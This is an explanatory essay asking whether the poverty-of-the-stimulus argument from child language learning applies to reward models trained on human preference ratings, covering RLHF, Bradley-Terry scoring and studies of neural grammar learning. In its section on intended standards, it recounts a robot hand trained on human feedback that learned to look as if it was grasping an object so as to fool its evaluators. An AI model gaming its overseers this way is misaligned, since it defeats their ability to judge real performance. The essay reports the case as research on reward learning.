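# Whether the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument applies to reward models trained on human ratings

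## How a reward model learns from ratings, and why it is compared with a child

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores any answer a chatbot might produce. Developers train it on human judgements so that the score predicts how much people would prefer the answer. Most of those judgements are pairwise ratings, in which one person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A developer may collect tens of thousands of these ratings, but people can ask a chatbot about anything, so the reward model has to score answers to prompts that no rater saw. The ratings may not determine how it generalizes to those prompts.

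Linguists have argued about a similar problem since the 1960s. Children hear a limited sample of speech, yet they learn grammatical rules that the sample seems to leave open. According to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, some bias within the child must determine which rules they learn. If the same reasoning applies to reward models, then the ratings only partly determine what these models reward, and biases in the models determine the rest.

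### From one rating to a score

Reward models come from a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps. People evaluate a model's outputs, developers fit a reward model that imitates the evaluations, and further training then pushes the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The detour is necessary because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A program can check a sum, but it can't check which of two poems is better, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from a course by the researcher Nathan Lambert, gives this as a typical case for preference data. People also find it far easier to compare two answers than to put a calibrated score on one, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar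 (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

Lambert gives a small example in *Lecture 2* of the same course. The prompt is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. Answer A is that molecules in the air scatter the short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. The rater picks it over answer B, a vague remark about light, the atmosphere and physics.

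Raters often compare two answers on a scale. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes a 5-point version that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an 8-point version with no midpoint, which forces a choice. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer the rater preferred. Raters follow detailed written instructions as well as their own taste. The company that buys the ratings and the company that supplies them agree on these instructions, which cover priorities and awkward cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 article that draws on legal theory, describes them as a policy that tells raters what to prefer.

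Now the reward model comes in. It takes the prompt together with answer A and outputs a number, then does the same for answer B. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the two numbers into a prediction about the rater:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, and P is the probability that a rater picks y over y′. The reward model gives answer y to prompt x the score r(x, y), which can be any number. The sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where e is roughly 2.718, converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, their difference is 0 and the formula gives 0.5. If y scores 2 points more than y′, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88, so the model in effect predicts that 88 raters in 100 would choose y.

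Suppose a rater picks answer A over answer B, but the untrained model scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.8. The gap, A's score minus B's, is −0.5, so the model's predicted probability that the rater picks A is only 0.38. Training penalises the model by −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the rater's choice. With natural logarithms, the penalty here is 0.97. Training then adjusts the network's weights to shrink the penalty, which raises A's score relative to B's. If the scores eventually reach 1.6 and −0.4, the gap is 2 and the penalty has fallen to 0.13.

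The pressure on the score gap equals 1 − P, so in the example it drops from 0.62 to 0.12 as the fit improves. Once a model gets the rated pairs right by a wide margin, by whatever method, further training does little to change that method. The network also uses the same weights for every answer, so an adjustment that raises the score of a sentence about blue light also changes the scores of many unrated answers. Which scores change, and by how much, depends on how the network represents text.

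The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the result. Pukdee and colleagues point out that the data therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant. This doesn't matter when ranking answers to a single prompt, because the ranking stays the same. The formula also assumes that each answer has one underlying quality score. If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices, and training can only find the closest fit.

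### What comes before and after the ratings

Developers build a reward model from a language model that has already gone through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a large amount of text. According to Lambert's RLHF Book, they usually start from a version that has also had some training in following instructions. They then add one small layer, which converts the network's internal representation of the whole prompt and answer into a single number, and train the model on the ratings. They usually go through the ratings just once, because repeated passes tend to make the model memorise its examples. The network therefore represents grammar, topics and tone, among other things, before it sees any ratings. It also inherits biases from pretraining, and these are a large part of what any comparison with children has to account for.

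Once the reward model is trained, developers use its scores to improve the answers a second model writes. In reinforcement learning, the writing model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In rejection sampling, developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, keep the highest-scoring ones and train the writing model on those. They can also leave the writing model unchanged and show the user the highest-scoring of several answers. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) mainly distinguishes between methods that train on feedback and methods that select among answers at the moment of use.

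All of these procedures search for high scores. If a reward model were used only to predict raters' choices between familiar pairs of answers, its errors on strange answers wouldn't matter, because it would never have to score them. But when a second model produces the answers and the procedure favors those with the highest scores, the strange answers that the reward model overrates are likely to be among them.

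The RLHF Book now describes RLHF as one of several parts of this stage of training. Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers train directly against that check. Many teams also replace some or all of their human raters with AI systems, largely because human ratings are expensive. The question about the poverty of the stimulus arises most clearly where neither method helps and human judgement is the only source for what counts as a good answer.

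### The intended standard

The intended standard is the rule for judging answers that the evaluators or their employers want the model to learn. Other rules can fit the same ratings. In the blue-sky example, the developer presumably wants the model to prefer accurate explanations, but answer A is also four words longer than the other answer and has more technical vocabulary. "Prefer accuracy", "prefer length" and "prefer technical terms" all fit that rating.

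Casper and colleagues describe a case in which the gap had practical consequences. Researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, and the evaluators judged it from two-dimensional images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to place itself between the evaluators' viewpoint and the object, where it looked as if it was grasping. The evaluators wanted it to grasp the object, but their ratings were equally consistent with wanting only the appearance of grasping. Casper and colleagues conclude more generally that a reward model learns from human approval, which is not the same as a record of what is good.

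The intended standard includes more than the written instructions. The instructions don't cover every case, and raters fill the gaps with judgement that the developer may be relying on without having spelled it out. It still makes sense to ask whether a model has learned the standard, provided people can say what the right verdict would have been in at least some cases.

### The comparison with a child

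A child learning grammar seems to be in a similar position. English speakers accept "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" and reject "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" Parents don't explain this to their children, as Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, but children still learn it. The child has to learn a grammar from sentences, much as the reward model has to learn an intended standard from ratings. Both must generalise from a finite sample, and more than one rule may fit that sample. Linguists who accept the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument reason that children arrive at the correct rule anyway, so something in the child must favour it. The corresponding claim about reward models would be that several standards fit the ratings, and that something in the model determines which one it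 learns.

A learner's prior, also called its inductive bias, is whatever makes it favour some rules over others that fit its data equally well. Pearl (2021), in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, illustrates the problem with a few points on a page and six ellipses drawn around them. Every ellipse contains all the points, so the points can't show which ellipse produced them. If every child settles on the same ellipse, the explanation must be something the child had before seeing the points. Pearl stresses that "prior" does not mean "innate". A child may have worked out the helpful knowledge from earlier experience, although an account of learning must eventually start from something built in. The same distinction applies to reward models, whose prior at the time of the first rating includes everything retained from pretraining, along with the design of the network and the training procedure.

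If the comparison with a child held, buying more ratings of the same kind would not single out the intended standard. A result by Pukdee and colleagues helps explain why. They prove that if Bradley–Terry scores can express the raters' tendencies, perfect training on unlimited data recovers the raters' choice probabilities for almost every pair of the sort that the data collection produces. The guarantee does not extend to other pairs. If "prefer accuracy" and "prefer length" agree on all pairs of that sort, more ratings of such pairs cannot distinguish the two rules. The developer would have to find pairs on which the rules disagree, or change the learner so that it favours the right one. If instead the comparison fails because ordinary ratings do include pairs that distinguish the rules, but too few of them or with too many errors, then buying more ratings is sensible. The difference matters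 financially, because Lambert puts even a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000.

Nobody seems to have published a full statement of this comparison, so it has to be pieced together from work on language acquisition and work on reward learning. Yang and colleagues test the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument on neural networks, but their networks learn grammar from text rather than from ratings. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, approach reward learning through causal inference. They treat generalisation to new prompts and answers as the key requirement for a reward model, and count mistaken causes among the persistent obstacles. For example, a model may attribute a preference to an answer's length when raters preferred the answer for its accuracy.

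Writers on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, have come closest to making the comparison with children, though they discuss values, whereas linguists discuss grammar. The essay *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* argues that how people acquire values within a lifetime is a better guide to AI than how evolution shaped them. A discussion titled *We successfully chisel out aligned kids because we understand their inductive biases well* includes an exchange about priors and who gets to choose them. One participant objects that children end up with values much like their parents' even when nobody sets out to teach them. Another replies that developers, unlike parents, control the learner's reward circuitry.

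### Kinds of evidence

Researchers who study child language classify a learner's data in two ways, both useful for describing ratings. Evidence is positive if it shows what is right, and negative if it shows that something is wrong or worse. It is also direct if it concerns the rule being learned, and indirect if it concerns something else from which the learner has to infer what it implies for that rule.

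Pearl illustrates the distinctions with where English puts question words. A child who hears "I saw what this penguin did" gets direct positive evidence that "what" belongs at the front of its clause. If the child says "I saw this penguin did what" and a parent answers that you can't say that, the correction is direct negative evidence. More often a parent just rephrases, perhaps with "Right, you saw what this penguin did". This is indirect negative evidence, because the child has to work out that the new wording replaced a mistake. As an example of indirect positive evidence, Yang and colleagues describe learning about one construction from a related one that moves a different kind of phrase to the front of a sentence.

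Ratings fit this scheme with some adjustment. If the rule is that accuracy matters more than length, a rater's choice of a short, accurate answer over a long, wrong one is direct evidence for it. The blue-sky pair is not, because accuracy and length favor the same answer there. Ratings on other matters might still count as indirect evidence, if the model can connect them to the rule. Every rating also marks one answer as worse, so a reward model gets a kind of negative evidence from each example, which no child does. That evidence is only relative, though. Both answers in a pair may be correct, or both wrong, and Lambert notes that the chosen one is often just the better of the answers the rater happened to see.

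## The argument about children's grammar, and how well it has held up

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument has several premises, and the comparison with reward models could break down at any one of them. The linguist Noam Chomsky, who introduced the argument, never gave it a fixed form, and his writings contain something closer to a cluster of related claims. Laurence and Margolis (2001), in *The Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, condense the cluster into six steps, which they defend. Paraphrased, the steps are:

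1. Many different sets of grammatical rules fit the patterns in the speech a child hears.
2. The correct set need not be simpler or more natural than its rivals, and usually isn't.
3. In many cases, an "empiricist learner" in the child's position has no access to the data that would pick out the correct set.
4. So if children were empiricist learners, they could not reliably arrive at the correct grammar.
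5. Children do reliably arrive at it.
6. So children are not empiricist learners.

Step 1 is the underdetermination premise, step 2 is the simplicity premise, step 3 is the missing-data premise, and step 5 is the success premise. Laurence and Margolis infer step 4 from steps 1 to 3, and the conclusion follows from steps 4 and 5.

An empiricist learner, in their sense, has no innate knowledge or bias specific to one subject, such as language, but it can have general abilities, like spotting patterns and preferring simple explanations. Everyone in the debate agrees that children start with some innate structure, since something has to explain why they can learn to talk. The dispute is over how much there is and whether any of it is specific to language. The argument's conclusion only rules out empiricist learners and doesn't specify what the helpful bias is.

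### One rule for asking questions

The standard example is the English yes/no question. To turn "Ecuador is in South America" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front. Here "is" counts as an auxiliary, a small class of verbs that also includes "can" and "has". A child who hears such questions could infer the rule "move the first auxiliary to the front" or the rule "move the main-clause auxiliary to the front". Both produce "Is Ecuador in South America?" They also agree on some sentences with two auxiliaries. In "Julie's telephone is working again now that the storm is over", the first "is" belongs to the main clause, so both rules move it.

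The two rules produce different questions from "That woman who is walking her dog is Tom's neighbour". The first "is" belongs to the relative clause and the second to the main clause. Fronting the first auxiliary gives "Is that woman who walking her dog is Tom's neighbour?", which English speakers reject. Fronting the main-clause auxiliary gives the correct "Is that woman who is walking her dog Tom's neighbour?" A child who hears a question like this has evidence against the first-auxiliary rule. Such deciding sentences are the equivalent of deciding pairs in ratings, which are pairs of answers that two otherwise agreeing rules rank in opposite orders.

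There are many more than two candidate rules. *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* (Legate and Yang, 2002) lists several, including "front the last auxiliary" and "front the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number". The prime-number rule works for "Ecuador is in South America", where "is" is the second word. But a child will soon hear "Is my little brother asleep?", which contradicts the rule because "is" is the fourth word of "My little brother is asleep". Ordinary speech eliminates many such rules. The argument depends on there being wrong rules that ordinary speech doesn't eliminate, and the first-auxiliary rule is the usual candidate.

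The incorrect rule also seems to fit the simplicity premise, because a child applying it only has to recognise auxiliaries and know which one comes first, while the correct rule also requires the idea of a main clause. Laurence and Margolis add that even recognising auxiliaries is hard, because "he is sleepy" and "he is sleeping" look so alike, yet "is" is a helping verb only in the second. A learner who confused helping verbs with ordinary ones might go from "He seems happy" and "Does he seem happy?" to "Does she could go?" The psychologist Karin Stromswold searched about 66,000 utterances containing auxiliaries, from 14 children, and found no errors that would reveal this confusion.

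Their Spanish example may be more persuasive to English speakers, who no longer notice the oddities of English. "Juan hizo arreglar el carro" means that Juan had someone fix the car, and adding "a Maria" makes Maria the person who fixes it. "Juan hizo afeitar a Pedro" means that Juan had someone shave Pedro. By analogy, adding "a Maria" here should make Maria the person who shaves him, but Spanish speakers reject that sentence and use a different construction. A learner who always chose the most natural extension of a pattern would get this wrong.

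### Three arguments under one name

People who cite the poverty of the stimulus don't always mean the same argument. Skidelsky (2016), in *The Poverty of the Stimulus Argument Once Again*, finds three versions in the literature, which differ a good deal in strength.

The underdetermination version of the argument starts from the observation that any finite body of speech fits many grammars. Since people in one community still end up with essentially the same grammar, it concludes that restrictive principles must guide them to it. Skidelsky objects that finite evidence underdetermines every theory, so if underdetermination alone proved innateness, everything people learn would have to count as innate. She counts Laurence and Margolis among the defenders of this version, but their six-step argument partly answers her objection. Its premises about simplicity and missing data are meant to explain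 why the usual ways of choosing between theories, taking the simplest or collecting more data, would not work for a child.

The second version is an inference to the best explanation. A child uses a particular rule, although what she hears is too poor for her to have worked it out, and the same is true of other rules. The best available explanation is that she brought some linguistic knowledge with her. Chomsky described the argument in these terms in 1980. Skidelsky thinks this version best fits the argument's empirical aims but proves less than its defenders want. It can show that a learner needs information specific to language, but not that this information is innate, because the child might have learned it in some way nobody has thought of yet. This version is the most useful for reward models, since developers can change the ratings or the network and see which explanation still fits.

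The boldest version of the argument is that learning a language from data alone is impossible. Suppose a child can't make sense of the speech around her unless she already knows some principle P. She can't have learned P from that speech, because she needed P to interpret it. If she learned P with the help of an earlier principle, the same question arises about that one, and so on until some principle is innate. Skidelsky calls this an armchair argument. Once someone grants that P is indispensable, counting sentences or running experiments would make no difference.

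The argument can also be read in a way that makes it true but nearly empty. Fodor and Crowther, in *Understanding stimulus poverty arguments*, call it "undeniably true" in the form their opponents gave it, because every learner comes to produce sentences that he or she never heard. But Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, point out that most learning algorithms go from a finite sample to an unlimited set of sentences, and that this implies no bias that a neutral learner would lack. By the same reasoning, a reward model's ability to score answers that no rater saw shows very little about its biases. Fodor and Crowther put more weight on the fact that different children extend what they have heard in the same directions, which does call for an explanation.

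In *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, the opponents, Pullum and Scholz (2002), wanted to test the claim that children learn particular rules without the evidence those rules require. They probably wouldn't accept the empty reading as theirs, since they explicitly set aside the fact that children hear only some of the sentences of their language.

### How often children hear the deciding sentences

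Pullum and Scholz set out what a linguist must do to prove a poverty-of-the-stimulus claim. The linguist must say exactly what rule children learn and identify the sentences that would have taught it. The linguist must then give reasons to think that nobody could learn the rule from data without those sentences, evidence that children don't hear them, and evidence that children learn the rule anyway. Pullum and Scholz examined four well-known cases and concluded that none met this standard.

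Geoffrey Sampson, another critic, had argued that no case could ever support the argument. He reasoned that a linguist who can cite sentences supporting a rule has admitted that the evidence exists, and one who can't has no grounds for believing in the rule. Pullum and Scholz thought this reasoning too hasty, because a linguist searching intensively might find evidence that is so rare in conversation that many children never hear it. The missing-data premise is therefore a claim about frequency, which people can check by counting how often such sentences occur.

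Chomsky had said that someone could go through a vast amount of experience "without ever finding such a case". In a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1987, Pullum and Scholz found that the 15th question was a deciding case: "How fundamental are the changes these events portend?" The 180th was even closer to Chomsky's examples: "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?" Because children don't read the *Wall Street Journal*, Pullum and Scholz also checked recorded conversations with a girl called Nina. In one session, when she was about two, adults asked her three such questions, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" If English fronted the first auxiliary, "was" would have moved instead of "is".

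Pullum and Scholz then estimated how many such questions a child hears. Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who recorded speech in 42 children's homes, had calculated that a child in a family on welfare hears about 10 million words by the age of three, far fewer than a child in a professional family. At 4 words per utterance, that comes to 2.5 million utterances. About 30% of what parents said to their children was questions, or 750,000 utterances. Pullum and Scholz estimated that at least 1% of these were deciding sentences, so a child would hear about 7,500 by the third birthday. Even if that figure is ten times too high, the child still hears 750, and they challenged defenders of the argument to say why that would not be enough.

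In reply, Legate and Yang accepted that deciding sentences occur, but asked how common they have to be before children can learn from them. (This is Charles Yang, not the lead author of the language-model study discussed below.) Nobody knows the answer directly, so they made a comparison with another choice that children settle at a similar age. Young English-speaking children often leave out the subject of a sentence, and they stop at around three. Linguists think they learn that English requires a subject from sentences with a dummy one, like "There's a man at the door". Legate and Yang found 140 of these in a random sample of 11,214 adult sentences, or about 1.2%. Sentences that show a word-order rule German and Dutch children learn by about the same age also made up around 1.2%. French children learn a rule about verb position much earlier, at about 18 months, and about 7% of sentences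 show it.

If the question rule works in the same way, deciding sentences should also make up about 1.2% of what children hear. Legate and Yang counted 14 among the 46,499 sentences in all 56 files of the Nina recordings. The file that Pullum and Scholz had cited contained more than any other. Recordings of a boy called Adam contained 4 among 20,372. Legate and Yang report these results as 0.068% and 0.045%, but those are shares of questions, and their 1.2% yardstick is a share of all sentences. As shares of all sentences, the figures are 0.03% for Nina and 0.02% for Adam, or one-fortieth and one-sixtieth of the yardstick. All 18 sentences were questions that began with a word such as "where" or "what", not yes/no questions, so they help with yes/no questions only if the child connects the two constructions.

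The two sides are closer on the facts than this exchange suggests. At the rate in the Nina recordings, the 2.5 million utterances that Pullum and Scholz assumed would contain about 750 deciding sentences, which matches their cautious estimate. The rate in the Adam recordings would give about 490. Chomsky exaggerated the rarity of deciding sentences in general, although he may have been right about yes/no questions addressed to small children. The two sides still disagree about whether several hundred examples, scattered over three years, are enough to teach the rule.

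Legate and Yang's yardstick gives the only quantitative answer, but they have to assume that two choices which children settle at the same age need equally frequent evidence. One example may be much more informative than another, and indirect evidence may help a child more with one choice than with the other. The ages may not match well either. Legate and Yang date the question rule to 3 years and 2 months, the age of the youngest child in the experiment they rely on, and many children that young still get these questions wrong. A later date would weaken their case only slightly, though, because a five-year-old has heard perhaps twice as much speech as a three-year-old, and they found a 40-fold gap.

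Even if a child heard more deciding sentences, she could still wrongly suppose that English lets speakers front either auxiliary, because every correct question she hears is compatible with that rule. Only information about what people don't say could rule it out, and children get little explicit correction. Pullum and Scholz deliberately left this problem out of their study.

### What networks learn from a child's share of text

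Lan and colleagues describe a more basic weakness in counting sentences. A count may be too low, because a learner could draw on evidence that nobody thought to look for, or too high, because a learner could treat a handful of rare examples as noise. The alternative is to train an actual learner on roughly what a child hears and test what it has learned.

Yang and colleagues did this with POSH-BENCH, a set of training texts and tests that they released in February 2026. They trained networks on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. The smaller sets were mostly transcribed speech and subtitles, along with simple written English. Most estimates of how much children hear by the age of five fall between 10 and 50 million words. Most of the networks were transformers, the design behind current chatbots, or LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. For comparison, they built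 5-gram models, which predict each word from just the four words before it.

The test covers four parts of English grammar. The first is question formation. The second is a set of limits on where question words can come from, which rule out "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" The third is what words like "herself" can refer to. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", it has to be the girl. The fourth is the contraction "wanna", which works in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?" The researchers wrote templates that produced 4,500 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" and "Did the man who the boy see will leave?" A model gets a pair right if it rates the grammatical sentence as more predictable, so guessing would score 50%.

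To test the missing-data premise directly, Yang and colleagues removed every deciding sentence that they could identify from one version of the training text. In a second version of the same size, they put examples back at their natural rates, about 0.2% of sentences for question formation and 0.07% for words like "herself". They did this for the three smaller sizes and left the 100-million-word text unfiltered. Their rate for question formation is several times higher than Legate and Yang's, though still well below the 1.2% yardstick. The transformers scored as follows:

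| Percentage of pairs right | 10M words, deciding sentences removed | 10M words, natural rate | 50M words, deciding sentences removed | 50M words, natural rate | 100M words, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on question words | 68.2 | 67.9 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 |
| Question formation | 55.7 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 51.9 |
| "Herself" and "himself" | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 73.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 64.9 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 92.1 |

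Even without deciding sentences, the transformers beat chance in all four areas after only 10 million words. Yang and colleagues conclude that indirect evidence carries more information than the missing-data premise allows. The results support this conclusion well for the limits on question words, but not for question formation, the most famous case. There, the transformers scored between about 54% and 56% without deciding sentences, and with 100 million unfiltered words they fell to 51.9%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The 5-gram model scored 60.7% on the smallest filtered text. A model that uses only four words of context can't keep track of a main clause across a relative clause, so its extra correct answers must have come from local word patterns, and the same may be true of a transformer that scores 56%.

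Putting the deciding sentences back made no consistent difference. On question formation, the models did slightly better without them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the removed sentences were complicated, and that the remaining text was easier to learn from. Alternatively, the models may not have learned the rule from either version, in which case we can learn little from the comparison about the value of the deciding sentences. Much more text does help. GPT-2, a 2019 model of the same design trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7% on question formation, and the far larger GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every part of the test.

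Children improve faster than the transformers did. According to earlier studies that Yang and colleagues collected, children's accuracy on question formation rises from 38% before the age of about four and a half to 80% in the following year or so. On words like "herself" it rises from 57.5% at around four to 89.4% at six, while the transformers reached only 73.1% after 100 million words. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the children had to produce questions or act out sentences. Producing a whole question correctly is harder than choosing between two, so a child's 38% isn't worse than a network's 55%. But the difference in tasks doesn't explain as easily why, on question formation, the children improved sharply and the networks didn't improve at all.

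Yang and colleagues then tested whether any of three added biases would close the gap, using the 10-million-word text each time. In the first test, they briefly trained the network on strings of nested brackets before training it on English, to prepare it for sentences within sentences. In the second, they used grammatical analyses of the training sentences to steer which words the network attended to. The third imitated a young child's limited memory by making the network favour nearby words at first and then gradually relaxing the limit. On broad tests of English grammar, the grammatical analyses helped most, followed by the memory limit. On POSH-BENCH the benefits were smaller, and no single bias helped throughout. The grammatical analyses helped with question formation and "herself", while the brackets and the memory limit together helped with the limits on question words. They tested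 only one version of each bias, so a different version might do better.

### When a network's failure counts as evidence

Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy found that networks learn a good deal about questions and related constructions, and concluded that the input is rich enough to learn them from. Lan, Chemla and Katzir responded by drawing the opposite conclusion from language models. They use a network as a stand-in for a learner with no special bias towards human grammar, without assuming that networks learn as people do. They argue that if such a learner fails on a child's share of text but people succeed, people must be bringing something extra.

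They tested constructions in which a question word stands in for a missing word later on. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", a name is missing after "with", leaving what linguists call a gap. A gap inside the subject of a clause is normally unacceptable, as in "I know who John's friendship with bothered William yesterday". Removing "William" creates a second gap and makes the sentence acceptable. Linguists call the first gap parasitic because it depends on the second. A similar pattern occurs with "and". In "I know what John looked for yesterday and will devour tomorrow", both halves have a gap and the sentence is fine, but adding "it" after "devour" makes it unacceptable.

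A network may find "William" more predictable than "yesterday" for reasons that have nothing to do with grammar, such as how common the words are. To allow for this, the researchers compared four versions of each sentence, with "who" or "that" near the beginning and with or without the later gap. They measured how surprising a word w was after the words before it:

S(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

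They then subtracted the surprise at the continuation without a gap from the surprise at the continuation with one. The network passes if the result is smaller after "who" than after "that". Suppose that after "who" the surprise is 9 bits for the gap and 7 for "William", a difference of 2. If the figures after "that" are 14 and 6, the difference is 8, and the network passes. It gives the gap a higher probability after "who" than after "that", even though after "who" it still gives the ungrammatical "William" a higher probability than the gap.

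In their 2022 preprint, Lan and colleagues ran this test on thousands of such sets with four networks. The smallest was trained on about as much language as a child receives in eight years, and the largest, GPT-3, on many lifetimes' worth. The networks passed on 69% to 98% of the sets with parasitic gaps and on 90% to 99% of the sets with "and". Lan and colleagues count this as failure because the mistakes include short, simple sentences on which speakers have clear judgements. In the journal version, they extend the comparison to seven networks, two of which were trained on 8.6 million words of speech to children, and reach the same conclusion.

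A network's failure would support the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument only if it came from poor input rather than an inadequate network. So the researchers retrained the smallest network after adding 5,440 sentences with parasitic gaps and 2,980 of the sentences with "and" to its training text. Its score rose from 77% to 100% on the first kind and from 88% to 98% on the second. They tentatively conclude that the network had always been able to learn the patterns, but ordinary text had too few examples.

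This is a better test than a simple pass or fail, and researchers could copy it for reward models by adding deciding pairs and retraining. But the result is less clear than the scores suggest. The added sentences came from the same templates as the test sentences. Lan and colleagues kept certain combinations of words out of the training set so the network couldn't memorise the answers, but it could still have learned the template rather than the general rule. The additions also made up only about a thousandth of the text by word count. If so few are enough to produce near-perfect scores, a moderately richer sample of ordinary speech might be enough too.

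The two groups differ partly over what counts as success. Yang and colleagues don't require perfect scores, since people make mistakes too, and they treat performance above chance as a sign that the input contains useful information. Lan and colleagues ask whether the network has learned what people know. A network that passes 90% of the time can meet Yang and colleagues' standard but fail Lan and colleagues'. The preprint doesn't report how people score on the same sentences, so it's unclear how close to 100% a fair standard should be.

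### The premises still in dispute

Neither side contests the underdetermination premise. The simplicity premise has had surprisingly little scrutiny, and Pullum and Scholz set it aside for lack of space. Whether the correct rule is simple depends on how the learner divides up a sentence. A child who hears a string of separate words will find the rule "front the first auxiliary" easier. But the correct rule is simpler for a child who already treats "that woman who is walking her dog" as a single unit, on a par with "she", because she can turn the long sentence into a question just as she turns "She is Tom's neighbour" into "Is she Tom's neighbour?" Laurence and Margolis would reply that the ability to group words in this way is what needs explaining. Yang and colleagues got a modest gain on question formation from grammatical analyses, which suggests that the grouping matters but doesn't show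 where a child gets it.

The success premise is secure for adults but less so for children. The main evidence is an experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, who had children between about three and six ask a character called Jabba questions such as "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse happy?" Legate and Yang report that none of the children fronted the wrong auxiliary and left the other in place, as the first-auxiliary rule would require. But accuracy was 38% in the younger group and 80% in the older one, so the children must have made other kinds of mistakes. The experiment shows that children avoid one tempting wrong rule from early on, but not that they have mastered the right one by the age of three.

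For other rules, there is even less evidence that children learn them. Linguists have claimed that children learn, without hearing enough evidence, that "one" can replace several words, as in "John has a blue glass but Alice doesn't have one". Pullum and Scholz found that the original argument cited no evidence that children do learn this. The argument also depends on stating the rule correctly, and in another of their four cases the rule turned out to be wrong. Children supposedly know that regular plurals can't come first in compounds, so "rats-eater" is bad but "mice-eater" is fine, yet English speakers freely say "securities-dealer" and "chemicals-maker".

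Most of the disagreement is still about the missing-data premise. Researchers used to dispute whether deciding sentences occur at all, but these sentences do occur. The dispute now is whether a learner with no bias towards human grammar could learn it from a few hundred of them, plus any indirect evidence in the rest of the input. Networks can't settle this yet, because nobody knows how neutral they are. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this, but think current networks are more likely to be biased towards the patterns of human language than against them, since engineers have spent decades improving them on language. If so, a network's failure is stronger evidence that the input is too poor than its success is that the input is rich enough.

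## Whether many different standards fit the same ratings

The argument that Laurence and Margolis set out for grammar can be rewritten for reward models, one step for each of theirs:

1. Many different standards fit the ratings in a reward model's training data.
2. The intended standard need not be simpler or more natural than its rivals, and often isn't.
3. In many cases, the deciding pairs that would single out the intended standard are missing from the ratings or too rare.
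4. So a reward model with no prior in favour of human standards could not reliably arrive at the intended one.
5. Reward models do reliably arrive at it.
6. So reward models have a prior that favours human standards.

The learner in step 4 takes the place of the empiricist learner. It can have general preferences, such as one for simple rules, but nothing in it favours what people value in an answer. The helpful prior in step 6 could come from pretraining on human writing.

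Step 5 also plays a different role for reward models. Nobody doubts that adults speak their own language, so linguists can infer a prior from that success, but it is still unclear whether reward models succeed. If they don't, steps 1 to 4 would help explain why, so the premises about underdetermination and missing data matter either way.

Skidelsky's objection that finite evidence underdetermines every theory also applies to step 1. The premise is interesting only if rival standards would still fit unlimited ratings of the usual kind.

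### Constants, sampling error and uncovered pairs

Some of what the ratings leave open makes no difference. Only score gaps affect the predictions, so a developer could add a constant C(x) to every score for prompt x, with a different constant for each prompt, without changing any comparison. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves this. These constants don't affect reinforcement learning either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard result about training with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The ideal outcome multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Adding a constant to the scores multiplies every answer's probability by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. The constants can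 mislead only someone who compares scores across prompts, because a poem that scores 4 isn't necessarily better than a proof that scores 1.

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if the model scores each answer once, as a whole. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks made up of many steps, in which people compare two stretches of behaviour of equal length. The usual assumption is that people choose the stretch with the larger total reward. Suppose the true reward is −1 for every step until the task is finished. Adding 2 to every step's reward raises both totals equally, so no comparison changes, but the best strategy is now to never finish. Knox and colleagues prove that under the usual assumption, even unlimited and exhaustive comparisons may fail to identify the reward when episodes can differ in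 length.

Sampling error is a second reason different standards can fit the same ratings, and collecting more ratings of the same kind reduces it. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, a model trained on 128 ratings misestimated the raters' choice probabilities by an average of 6.9 percentage points. With 131,072 ratings, the average error fell to 2.8 points.

More ratings of the same kind don't show how raters would judge pairs unlike any they have compared. Zhao gives the example of a medical question where the rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The choice leaves unclear how much the rater valued caution or concision, and how the same person would compare two longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues note that this kind of underdetermination persists at any sample size and can make an irrelevant feature indistinguishable from a relevant one.

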